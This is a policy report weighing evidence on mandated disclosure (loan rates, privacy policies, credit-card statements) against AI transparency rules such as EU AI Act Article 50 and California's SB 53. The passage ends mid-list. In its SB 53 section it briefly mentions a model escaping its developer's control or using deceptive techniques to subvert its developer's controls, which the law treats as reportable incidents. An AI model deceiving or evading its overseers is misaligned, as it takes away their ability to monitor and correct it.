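# The Track Record of Mandated Disclosure as a Guide to AI Transparency Rules

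## What mandated disclosure is and what the AI rules require

Mandated disclosure is a legal requirement that one party, usually a business, give another, usually its customers, information meant to improve their decisions. Unlike a ban or a safety standard, a disclosure rule does not restrict the product itself. For example, a lender may offer an expensive loan as long as it tells the borrower the price.

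Loans are a standard example of mandated disclosure. The US Truth in Lending Act of 1968 makes lenders state the cost of credit as an annual percentage rate, so that borrowers can compare offers with different fees and repayment periods. A 1990 US law required a uniform table of calories, fat and other nutrients on most packaged food. Privacy policies are probably the disclosures people see most often. California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post one since 2004, and European data protection law makes organisations tell people what data they collect and why. An interest rate is one number, a food label is a short table in a fixed layout, and a privacy policy is a long piece of prose that the company writes itself.

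For any of them to do its job, a chain of things has to happen:

1. Lawmakers require the right facts, meaning facts that bear on a decision.
2. The company states those facts truthfully.
3. Someone notices the disclosure.
4. That person reads it.
5. That person understands it.
6. That person acts on it, for instance by choosing another product, using this one more carefully or filing a complaint.
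7. The company changes its conduct.

A borrower completes the reader's part of the chain by seeing 29% on one loan offer and 18% on another, understanding that the higher rate means paying more, and taking the cheaper loan. If enough borrowers do the same, the more expensive lender has a reason to cut its rate. But the chain has seven steps, and if each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would work only about 48% of the time.

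That arithmetic is only an illustration, and it is too pessimistic in one respect, because disclosure can work without every customer completing every step. A few careful shoppers may be enough to make a seller change its behavior, and the reader may be a journalist, an inspector or a piece of software. Most disputes about disclosure concern which step fails and whether anything can replace it, so this report uses the seven steps to organize the arguments and evidence that follow.

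Lawmakers have relied heavily on disclosure in their first rules for AI. These rules are easiest to sort by intended reader. Some require a short notice for ordinary users, while others require developers to publish or file long safety documents that only experts and officials are likely to open.

### Notices for ordinary users: Article 50 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its transparency article, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives separate duties to providers, who develop an AI system and market it under their own name, and deployers, who use a system in their professional work. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that they are told it is an AI (the AI-identity notice). Providers must also put machine-readable marks in synthetic images, video, audio and text. Deployers must tell people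 when a system is identifying their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also label deep fakes, as well as AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the purpose is to help people make informed decisions, calibrate their trust in AI and avoid deception. Calibrating trust is a looser goal than any in the loan example. A borrower who acts on an interest rate ends up with a different loan, which a researcher can count. But a person who learns that a helpdesk is a chatbot might double-check its answers, ask for a human or carry on as before, and it isn't obvious which of these would be a success.

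The Commission has also written guidelines on how to apply the article, and approved their content on 20 July 2026, as document C(2026) 5054, thirteen days before the duties began. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready, and the guidelines were to apply only from then. The Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November 2026, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages. Article 50 binds companies directly, whether or not the guidelines have been adopted. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Still, national regulators will presumably start from the guidelines when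 they decide whom to pursue.

The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) sets out four conditions for requiring the AI-identity notice. The system must be an AI system, which excludes an ordinary out-of-office email. It must be meant to interact, which excludes a spam filter. The interaction must be direct, so no notice is required when a human agent uses AI to help draft replies. The interaction must also be with a natural person. Companies may skip the notice where the AI is obvious, but the Commission reads that exception narrowly and says it should cover only cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A code-review tool that only professional developers can use qualifies, but a chatbot on a shopping site generally does not, because people can know that chatbots exist without recognising one.

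The most ambitious part of the guidelines concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as making bookings, handling correspondence or negotiating a purchase. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. For example, a restaurant owner who takes a call from a booking agent should learn that the caller is a machine and which customer it is calling for.

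That second item goes beyond the article, which, as the Commission restates it, requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission included it because people need to know where an agent's authority comes from and who answers for its actions. That is a good reason, but a provider could argue that the Commission has added a duty in a non-binding document, and a court may have to settle the point.

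Providers often cannot tell in advance whom an agent will contact. According to the European Commission, a provider that cannot rule out contact with people should build the agent to identify itself whenever the agent is reasonably likely to meet a person, including one who represents a company. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

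None of this guarantees that the statement is true, because a fraudster's agent can claim to act for anybody. The guidelines partly address the problem by recommending that agents prove their identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner", and they point to the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store electronic proof of who an agent is and what it may do. A provider can comply without using this suggested technique.

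The Commission's approach to the form of the notice clearly draws on the history of fine print, which few people read. A disclosure does not satisfy the duty if it appears only in terms and conditions, behind a link or in documentation. Vague labels like "assistant", blanket lines that "services on this website use AI" and technical remarks that the system "uses LLMs" also fail, as do invisible watermarks. A plain sentence at the start of a chat, a spoken statement at the start of a call, or a label at the top of an email written by an agent is enough. Of the seven steps, these rules target noticing, reading and understanding. Reading and understanding should rarely be the obstacle when the notice is a single short sentence.

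Getting people to notice a disclosure is harder. The Commission thinks one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, and it warns that too many notices cause "banner blindness", where people stop seeing them. But it expects reminders in riskier settings, which include long or emotionally intense conversations, AI companions, services that children or elderly people use, advice on money, law or health, and situations where users need to keep control over an agent's actions. A system must also answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI, and must clarify this when a person seems confused about it.

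These two concerns conflict, especially for agents. A busy user whose agent discloses that it is an AI at every authorisation and every report will see the same message dozens of times a week. Under the guidelines, providers should keep notices proportionate to the context, but the guidelines give no number or test for when reminders become so frequent that users stop noticing them.

The Article 50 notice duty does not cover back-end calls between AI systems, including agents, if their outputs are not meant to reach a person. If a customer's shopping agent negotiates with a retailer's sales agent, neither has to give the other the notice. The duty applies when either agent writes to a person, and the customer's agent still has to identify itself to the customer. This boundary is sensible for a rule about deceiving people, but the notice does nothing for an AI that reads on a person's behalf.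 Proposals for disclosures aimed at agents are meant to fill that gap.

The marking duty is the only part of Article 50 written for software. Providers must make AI-generated content detectable by technical means, and people benefit only if some platform or tool detects the mark and shows them the result. Systems already on the market before August were given until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations* (2026). The Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks and help people detect AI content, but the Act does not require this of platforms that merely host or transmit other people's content.

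### State notice laws in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of Article 50. It has a general ban on deceptive commercial practices, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, and a growing number of state laws. The law firm DLA Piper surveyed the state laws in January 2026 in *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise*. Under the general ban, a business often has to disclose that it is using a chatbot if customers would not expect one and its presence would probably affect what they do.

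The state laws differ mainly in what triggers the notice. In Maine, a business must disclose a bot whenever it might mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human, and a plaintiff need not prove that anyone was fooled. New Jersey's rule covers only the sale or advertising of merchandise and real estate. California's general bot law is narrower still, because it applies only to someone who uses a bot with intent to mislead, for the purpose of deceiving the other person and encouraging a transaction. That intent is hard to prove. Utah makes sellers answer truthfully if a consumer asks whether they are dealing with AI, unless the sellers have already given a clear notice. Its stricter rule for state-regulated professionals requires a prominent notice at the start of high-risk interactions. Colorado's AI Act, as it stood in January 2026, required the notice for consequential decisions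 in fields such as housing, lending and health care.

Separate laws require certain disclosures from companion chatbots in New York and California and from mental health chatbots in Utah. DLA Piper attributes these laws to concerns about harms other than commercial deception. That changes how people are supposed to use the information. A shopper who learns that the salesperson is a bot might discount the sales pitch, but it is much less clear what a lonely person should do with repeated reminders that a companion is artificial, which that person very likely knew already.

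The firm advises advertisers to err on the side of transparency until the law settles. If many companies follow this advice, Americans will see AI notices in many cases where no statute requires them. This would spare companies some legal risk, but people would also get used to the notices faster, which is what worries the European Commission.

### Documents for experts and officials: California's SB 53

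SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, instead addresses catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

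The Act covers "frontier developers", those that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Large frontier developers, whose annual revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they set danger thresholds, test models against them, apply safeguards, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and manage risks from their own internal use of AI. They must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

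Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only include a website, a contact mechanism, the release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses and general restrictions, none of which concerns safety testing. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer can meet the requirement with a system card, the report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards that leading developers already publish at release. The requirement therefore mostly makes an existing industry practice mandatory. The legislature acknowledged this and explained that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

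Other disclosures go only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request. Starting in 2027, it will get an annual summary from the office with the details anonymised and aggregated.

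The definition of an incident is also narrower than the phrase suggests. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, as does loss of control. One category requires no injury. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A near miss that involves no deception may therefore never reach the office. This is a weakness in the first of the seven steps, the choice of facts.

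SB 53 does more than most disclosure laws to ensure that developers' published statements are true. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it protects employees with safety responsibilities who report violations. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

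AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's full text, including the penalty clause. Under that clause, a large developer is liable for failing to publish, for making misleading statements, for failing to report an incident, and for failing to follow its own framework. The attorney general can therefore act when a developer breaks the commitments it published, even if no member of the public has read them.

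The clause covers only large frontier developers, so it sets no civil penalty for a smaller developer that skips its transparency report. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. These companies probably worry less about the money than about the publicity of a lawsuit.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states that have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, also the deadline for large developers to register with the state, and Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated enforcement unit on 17 November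 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act's terms are stricter than California's. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027.

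Whether the state laws last depends partly on the federal government. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but that six months later they were increasingly doing so. In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* notes that the draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would therefore replace state disclosure rules with federal ones, at least for frontier models. Chatbot notice laws look safer under that wording, since they concern how businesses use AI, not how developers build it. SB 53 does not apply where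 federal law preempts it. New York was still hiring enforcement staff in November.

Lawmakers now disagree mainly about who should collect the disclosures and on what terms, and much less about whether disclosure is the right instrument. The notices show one sentence to millions of people who may have no particular use for it, while the frameworks and system cards put a great deal of technical material on websites that most of those people will never visit. Who will read these disclosures, and what will they do differently?

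## The case that mandated disclosure fails

Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Carl Schneider, a professor of law and internal medicine at the University of Michigan, conclude from the record of disclosure law that hardly anyone reads what companies must tell them, and that the few who do mostly carry on as before. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of the pair's book of the same name, Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that mandated disclosure "may be the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American ...".

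The book grew out of a 2011 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. The draft version, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), defines its target narrowly. It objects to a technique in which a lawmaker decides what an ordinary person needs to know to choose well and makes a better-informed party provide it in a standard form. It does not claim that information never helps anyone. Ben-Shahar and Schneider searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such duties, on payday lenders, dog breeders, art dealers and many others. Schools for traffic violators, for example, have to warn applicants that they might meet repeat offenders there.

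They claim that mandated disclosure usually fails, and also that it is bound to fail however it is redesigned. Most of the evidence they cite bears on the first, weaker claim.

### Lawmakers, companies and readers

The argument that mandated disclosure is bound to fail is that it needs three parties to do difficult jobs well. Lawmakers have to find a problem that needs regulating, judge correctly that information would solve it, choose the right facts to disclose and describe the duty in words that companies can follow. Companies then have to interpret the duty, collect the data and deliver it, often against their own interests. Readers have to find the information, understand it, work out what it means for their own case and choose accordingly.

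Medicine is a useful test because doctors mostly have no wish to hide anything from their patients. Informed consent law requires them to explain a treatment's risks and alternatives before the patient agrees to it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of conversations between doctors and patients in which only 9% of decisions met the researchers' criteria for a complete discussion. Patients often fail to absorb even a thorough explanation, and commonly answer a third to a half of simple questions correctly immediately afterward. Another team tried to teach people how their health plans paid doctors, first by post and then in phone calls with repetition and quiz questions, but most still could not answer more than half of the questions.

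The annual percentage rate on loans should be the best case for disclosure, because Congress debated the Truth in Lending Act for eight years and regulators have revised the rules repeatedly since. Borrowers became more aware of the rate, but according to one study cited in the article, 90% of consumers misunderstand how it relates to the interest rate the lender quotes. Many also seem to think the rate applies to the original sum rather than the balance still owed, so they expect a finance charge about twice the actual one.

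A borrower who misunderstands an annual rate can still choose 18% over 29%, which is usually the right choice if the loans are otherwise alike. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that loans often differ in other ways. A borrower cannot tell from a single rate whether to prefer a long loan with low monthly payments or a short one with less total interest, or how much a penalty for early repayment matters to someone who may move house.

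### Forms that are too long, and too many forms

People who complain about disclosures usually complain about length. Ben-Shahar and Schneider use the term "overload problem" for a document that holds more than its reader can use. The privacy form at Schneider's own university hospital ran to six large pages, in print that he could not read even with glasses on. Regulators have been trying for decades to produce shorter, clearer forms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that this can be done for the decisions that matter, since a shorter form will leave out something that some reader needed.

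They treat accumulation as a separate problem, because there would be too many forms even if each one were excellent. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, an essay about the book in The Regulatory Review, gives the example of home loans. After the financial crisis, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau designed a new mortgage form that scored well in experiments with people. But a borrower at a real closing gets at least 50 forms, which can easily exceed a hundred pages, and the Bureau's form is one of them. The others come from other statutes, on subjects such as insurance, tax and fraud, and no single agency has the authority to reduce the total.

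The book compares people's attention to a common pasture on which every lawmaker grazes a few animals. Each new notice uses up a little attention and weakens all the others, but the case for any particular notice never includes this loss. The book imagines a day in the life of a person who reads every disclosure, pausing the television to read the fine print in a commercial and then studying the warning label on the toaster. Ben-Shahar (2017), in *The Failure of Transparency*, testimony to a US House hearing on companies' use of algorithms and data, cited an estimate, then about ten years old, that reading every privacy notice a typical person receives in a year would take 76 full working days.

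Overload and accumulation call for different remedies, and the remedy for one can worsen the other. An agency can cure overload by shortening its own form, but this does not cure accumulation, and short notices are so easy to require that lawmakers are likely to require more of them.

### Why lawmakers keep choosing it

If disclosure's record is so poor, its popularity needs explaining. Ben-Shahar and Schneider start with what they call trouble stories, in which a family loses its house or a patient dies, and the public demands action. In hindsight one can nearly always name a fact that would have saved the victim, so requiring companies to state that fact looks like a direct response. Such stories create pressure only for more rules, since nobody campaigns on behalf of the customer who paid slightly more because of a pointless form.

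Disclosure also has few opponents. It leaves prices and products alone, which suits believers in free markets, and it treats people as capable of deciding for themselves. It costs the government almost nothing. Businesses tolerate it because they expect something worse otherwise. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to zero. When a disclosure fails, its supporters can always blame its length or timing and propose another version.

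Something similar happened with AI in 2025, when California's legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which could have kept the chatbots away from minors unless companies proved them safe. He signed SB 243, which requires operators to tell users that they are dealing with an AI and to repeat the notice every three hours to users they know are minors. A Georgetown University commentary describes this outcome as favouring disclosure, with remedies after harm occurs, over outright prohibition. SB 243 also bars sexually explicit exchanges with known minors, so it is not purely a disclosure law. Nor does it follow that Newsom chose wrongly, since a ban until proof of safety would have drawbacks of its own. But the law followed the pattern Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, in which tragic cases lead to demands for action and lawmakers respond by requiring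 a notice.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider think most people want advice and have little use for data. People facing an unfamiliar choice ask a friend, follow the doctor or look at a rating, because they want someone who knows the subject to tell them what to do. In one study their book cites, half of patients wanted their doctor to make the treatment decision. Ben-Shahar wrote that "pelting the unsophisticated and inexpert with data" cannot improve decisions that take expertise.

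On this view, reviewers, advisers and other intermediaries replace mandated disclosure and do not need the mandates to do their work. That is plausible for a toaster or a hotel, which a reviewer can buy or visit, but much less plausible where only the company holds the facts. A journalist can try out a chatbot, but she cannot find out how its developer tested whether it would help with biological weapons unless the developer discloses this.

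### What researchers saw when they watched people

The claim that nobody reads fine print long rested on common sense and a few anecdotes. In one, the software company PC Pitstop hid an offer of $1,000 in a license agreement for any user who wrote in to claim it. The first user wrote in after four months and 3,000 downloads.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used records of what people clicked on to measure how many shoppers read software license agreements. The final version, published in 2014, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the license agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The researchers judged this far too few for the careful readers to discipline sellers on everyone else's behalf. Since a license is only a click away, they concluded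 that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it, and that making licenses easier to find would not help much.

The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts model legal principles, had recommended that software sellers display their terms more openly so that customers would read and compare them. Florencia Marotta-Wurgler tested this idea in *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, which tracked 47,399 households' visits to 81 software retailers, some of which already displayed their terms more prominently than others. The prominent licenses were about 0.36 percent more likely to be viewed. A companion paper, *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (2012), found that the few shoppers who read the license were just as likely to buy the product when it was one-sided as when it was fair.

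That last result is more troubling for defenders of disclosure because it concerns people who did open the document. They may have skimmed it, or read a harsh term and decided it would probably never affect them, but either way the seller lost no business. The findings are limited, though, because they come from one market, where the purchase is usually cheap and the buyer expects little trouble. A software license is also a contract that the seller writes to protect itself, unlike a table of facts that a regulator has designed for comparison.

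Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited students in a communications class to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop, whose terms of service included clauses that nobody should accept. Sovern's *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network* puts the number of students at 543. The terms said that the network would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would hand over their first-born child as payment. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2018) reports that 98% of participants missed these clauses. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, and 93% agreed to them. Since only 2% noticed the planted clauses, most of the roughly 7% who declined must have had some other reason.

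Students joining a network in a class exercise have little at stake, and no court would enforce the clause about the child. But the result does not seem to be limited to young people. The same researchers repeated the exercise with 500 people aged 50 and over, this time with a clause requiring them to give up a kidney or another spare organ. According to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service*, 77.6% accepted the privacy policy without opening it.

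*Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether simplifying long documents like these makes them work better. Its online survey posed as research into treatments for sexually transmitted diseases and asked respondents about their own risky sexual behavior. Before the questions, each respondent saw either a blank screen or one of six versions of the same privacy policy. The versions ranged from one that followed none of the experts' advice on clear drafting to one that followed all of it, with plain titles, concrete examples and readable type. The format had little or no effect on what people understood, what they expected their rights to be, or how much they were willing to reveal.

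The policy was terrible. It said openly that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and not lock it up. Respondents were nevertheless pleased with it, as were those who had seen the blank screen, Adam Chilton recalled in University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*. Ben-Shahar had already published a book predicting this sort of result, and the two researchers worried that readers would distrust them for it, so they circulated a draft before collecting any data. This was a good precaution, but some doubt remains because people who have agreed to fill in a survey about sex for a market research firm may already have decided to trust it.

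*Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?* (Strahilevitz and Kugler, 2016) reports a companion experiment in which large samples of Americans read short excerpts from the privacy policies of Facebook, Yahoo and Google. Some read vague wording, including passages that courts had found inadequate, and others read wording that spelled out the practice. Many read closely, but the two groups gave much the same answers, so getting people to read would not have been enough. Participants who found it creepy that Google analysed their email believed they had authorised it, even when the text they read did not say so. The University of Chicago account suggests this is because ordinary people already believe that companies are generally allowed to do such things, and the wording does little to change that belief.

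### A disclosure and a ban in the same law

The CARD Act, the US credit card reform of 2009, included both a disclosure rule and limits on what banks could charge, so its effects can be used to compare the two approaches. In *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks from 2008 to 2012. The law covered consumer cards but not small-business cards, which work in much the same way, so the researchers could compare how the two groups changed when the rules took effect.

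The limits reduced what customers paid in fees. Banks could no longer charge a customer for going over the credit limit unless the customer had opted in to the fee, and the fee for a first late payment, which had often been $40, fell to around $25. For customers with weak credit scores, fees fell by about $58 per account per year. The researchers estimated savings of $11.9 billion a year across the whole market, and they found no sign that banks had raised interest rates or cut lending to make up for the lost fees.

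The disclosure rule required each monthly statement to show how long the debt would last if the customer paid only the minimum, and what monthly payment would clear it in 36 months. The share of accounts paying at about the 36-month rate rose from 5.3% to 5.7%. The researchers estimated that this saved customers at most $57 million a year in interest, about 0.5% of what the fee limits saved, and they found no evidence that payments rose overall.

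The two rules had different jobs, so the 200-to-one gap in savings is not a direct comparison of how well they worked. The fee limits stopped banks from collecting certain charges, whereas the payment box tried to persuade people with debts to pay more each month, using money that many of them may not have had. Banks also put the box only on the monthly statement, which people who bank online rarely open, so a better-placed notice might have done more. Adding a box to a statement that banks already send is cheap, and if it really saves tens of millions of dollars a year, it may well be worth having. The comparison does show how much lawmakers would have given up had they passed only the disclosure rule, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider fear that lawmakers often do stop at disclosure.

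### Objections

Ryan Bubb, a law professor at New York University, agrees with most of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of mandated disclosure but rejects their recommendation. His review of the book, *TMI?* (Bubb 2015), distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Ben-Shahar and Schneider show that disclosure does little for deliberate thinking, because people rarely engage in it. But some disclosures, such as a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet, act on intuition and do not require careful reading. One study estimated that graphic labels had cut Canada's smoking rate by between 12% and 20%.

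Bubb examined survey data on how many of every 100 smokers people expect smoking to kill. The right answer is about 50, and only 41.5% of smokers guessed too low, so a label that raises everyone's estimate moves most smokers further from the truth. Such a label is defensible as a way to reduce smoking, but it doesn't inform people, and a regulator confident enough to steer them could often restrict the product instead. California's three-hourly reminder to minors seems to be a similar kind of disclosure. It gives teenagers no new information, so if it works at all, it must work by interrupting their absorption in the conversation.

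The sharper disagreement is over whether to abandon mandated disclosure altogether. Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that it should be "presumptively barred", and they compare it to bloodletting, which doctors were right to give up before they had a replacement. Bubb replies that lawmakers should judge each disclosure requirement on evidence. Restaurant hygiene grades, for example, were followed by less foodborne illness in Los Angeles but brought no health benefit in San Diego or New York. Bubb wants to know what Los Angeles did differently. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that searching for a version that works keeps a failed technique in use.

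Both have a point, but the accumulation problem probably decides the question. If printing were the only cost of a bad notice, Bubb would be right, and regulators could test each notice and keep the good ones. But a test of one notice does not measure how much attention it draws away from the others, so a regulator could approve a hundred notices on good evidence and end up with a stack that nobody reads. A presumption against new notices is a crude way to account for this effect. Case-by-case review seems unlikely to account for it unless some office manages the total number of notices.

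Bubb also asks what companies would reveal without a mandate, and cites a study of salad dressing. Before a 1990 law required nutrition labels, makers of low-fat dressing usually printed the fat content and makers of fatty dressing usually did not. When the law forced them all to print it, sales of the fattest dressings fell. Ben-Shahar and Schneider discuss the same study and call nutrition labelling relatively successful, but they suspect that tastes were already shifting towards low-fat food. Their argument seems to depend on that suspicion, because a clear success would show that mandated disclosure is not bound to fail, even if it did not show that disclosure works in general.

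Other critics think the book misidentifies the problem. The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015) introduced a series of seven essays on it, and the sixth argues that ineffective disclosure is a symptom of weak regulation. The critic calls disclosure "a fig leaf for not regulating" and argues that people hate having to choose among 30 prescription drug plans more than they hate reading about them. The fine print does harm because the law lets a company take away a customer's right to a jury trial, or use personal data in unexpected ways, as long as the text mentions it somewhere. On this account, abolishing mandated disclosure would help nobody if the law still allowed companies to do this.

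The essay in The Regulatory Review is also scathing about the book's trust in markets and intermediaries, since businesses pay people to write reviews and drug companies sometimes hide unfavourable trial results. Ben-Shahar and Schneider can fairly answer that they never claimed every problem would solve itself, and that they want lawmakers to do the harder work of fitting a solution to each problem. Still, they leave that work almost entirely to others, and a legislator who took away only the message that disclosure is useless might conclude that no rule is needed. The critic and the authors do agree that a disclosure should not by itself have legal consequences. A company should not be able to defend unfair conduct by pointing to a page that it knew nobody would read.

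### Whether "nobody reads" proves "no effect"

Ben-Shahar told Congress in 2017 that disclosure rules were "entirely ineffective" and had failed without exception in every field of consumer protection. This goes beyond both the evidence and the 2010 article, in which he and Schneider wrote that disclosure fails regularly "though not inevitably" and counted nutrition labels as a partial exception.

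Reading rates describe only the fourth of the seven steps. In their 2009 working paper, Bakos and colleagues say their finding rules out one mechanism, a minority of careful readers who keep sellers honest. They add that it does not prove license terms are unfair, because sellers may also worry about their reputations. Shoppers were somewhat more likely to open the licenses of small companies and of free software, which suggests that people save their reading for sellers they have reason to doubt. Ignoring a familiar company's license may therefore be a reasonable risk.

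The studies that measured what people did are stronger evidence. In them, readers still bought, respondents revealed as much as before, and cardholders paid about the same. Together, these studies make a good case that long or low-stakes disclosures rarely work by changing what customers choose. They did not measure whether disclosure changes what companies do.

One of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's own examples shows that a disclosure can have a large effect even when its intended readers ignore it. Some US states publish report cards on how heart surgeons' patients fare. Patients rarely know about these cards and even more rarely use them. Yet a careful study that the article cites found that, after the cards were introduced, doctors and hospitals grew reluctant to treat the most severely ill, which led to higher costs and worse results for the sickest patients. This counts against report cards,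 as Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue. But if publication can make hospitals behave worse when hardly any patients read the cards, it might sometimes make a company behave better.

### What follows for AI notices

Ben-Shahar and Schneider wrote before the current AI laws, but their argument yields fairly definite predictions about them. The AI-identity notice avoids the overload problem because it is a single sentence, but it contributes to the accumulation problem. DLA Piper points to a New York law, in effect since June 2026, that adds to the state chatbot notices by requiring advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", the artificial people in their advertisements. Disclosure requirements are also accumulating for companies. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026) list frameworks, transparency reports and training data summaries among the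 documents that state laws now require, and note that several states passed or amended such laws within a few months.

If the argument is right, people will see the first few AI notices and then stop noticing them. Those who do notice them will mostly buy, confide and believe as they would have anyway, a prediction researchers have tested. Lawmakers will respond by asking for larger or more frequent notices. When customers complain that a chatbot misled them, companies will defend themselves by pointing to the notice that it was a chatbot.

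The argument applies much less to safety frameworks and incident reports under laws like California's SB 53. It concerns standard disclosures meant to help ordinary people make choices, and nobody expects ordinary people to choose a chatbot by reading its developer's threshold for cyberattack risk. An official who receives a dozen incident reports doesn't have the inexperience or lack of time that keeps mortgage borrowers from using their disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about lawmakers and companies still apply, since lawmakers may require the wrong facts and developers may present them in a flattering way.

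In his advice to Congress on data privacy, Ben-Shahar proposed starting with the harm instead of with disclosure. He argued that collecting data is not harmful in itself and that a security breach hurts people when thieves use the data for fraud, so the law might insure consumers against those losses where they aren't already protected. By the same reasoning, lawmakers would first identify the harm they fear from a particular AI system. If an AI agent might spend a user's money badly, making its provider bear certain losses would protect even users who read no disclosures. If a companion chatbot might encourage a teenager to self-harm, the law can regulate what the chatbot may do. If nobody can name a harm, Ben-Shahar and Schneider would drop the notice without replacing it.

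That last step is the hardest to accept for AI. The critics judge a disclosure by whether it leads to better decisions, but a person who spends an hour confiding in what she believes is a human being has arguably been wronged even if she would have made the same decisions knowing the truth. A ban on deception addresses that wrong more directly than a banner does. Utah's duty to answer truthfully when a consumer asks whether she is talking to an AI comes close to such a ban, and it doesn't take up the attention of people who don't ask.

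## The case that short, well-placed disclosure changes choices

Some of disclosure's best-known defenders agree with Ben-Shahar and Schneider about much of its record. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended readers. But they think these failures have causes that lawmakers can identify and avoid.

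They defend what they call targeted transparency, in which the government makes companies publish specific facts in a standard format to reduce a specific risk or improve a service. This is narrower than a freedom-of-information law, which opens records for their own sake. One example is the fuel economy label for new cars that US agencies redesigned in 2011, which shows how a car performs compared with other vehicles.

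*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), an article in *Science*, describes an "action cycle" much like the seven-step chain, but with an extra link in which sellers must notice that buyers are choosing differently and improve the product because it is profitable to do so. The scholars' Transparency Policy Project adds that this is likely only when the information becomes part of both sides' everyday routines, as when a shopper checks the fat content as habitually as the price.

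Their conditions amount to a checklist:

1. Buyers lack a fact that matters, and sellers have too little reason to volunteer it.
2. Experts agree on how to measure the fact, and a company can state it simply and in the same format as its competitors.
3. The fact reaches buyers when and where they decide.
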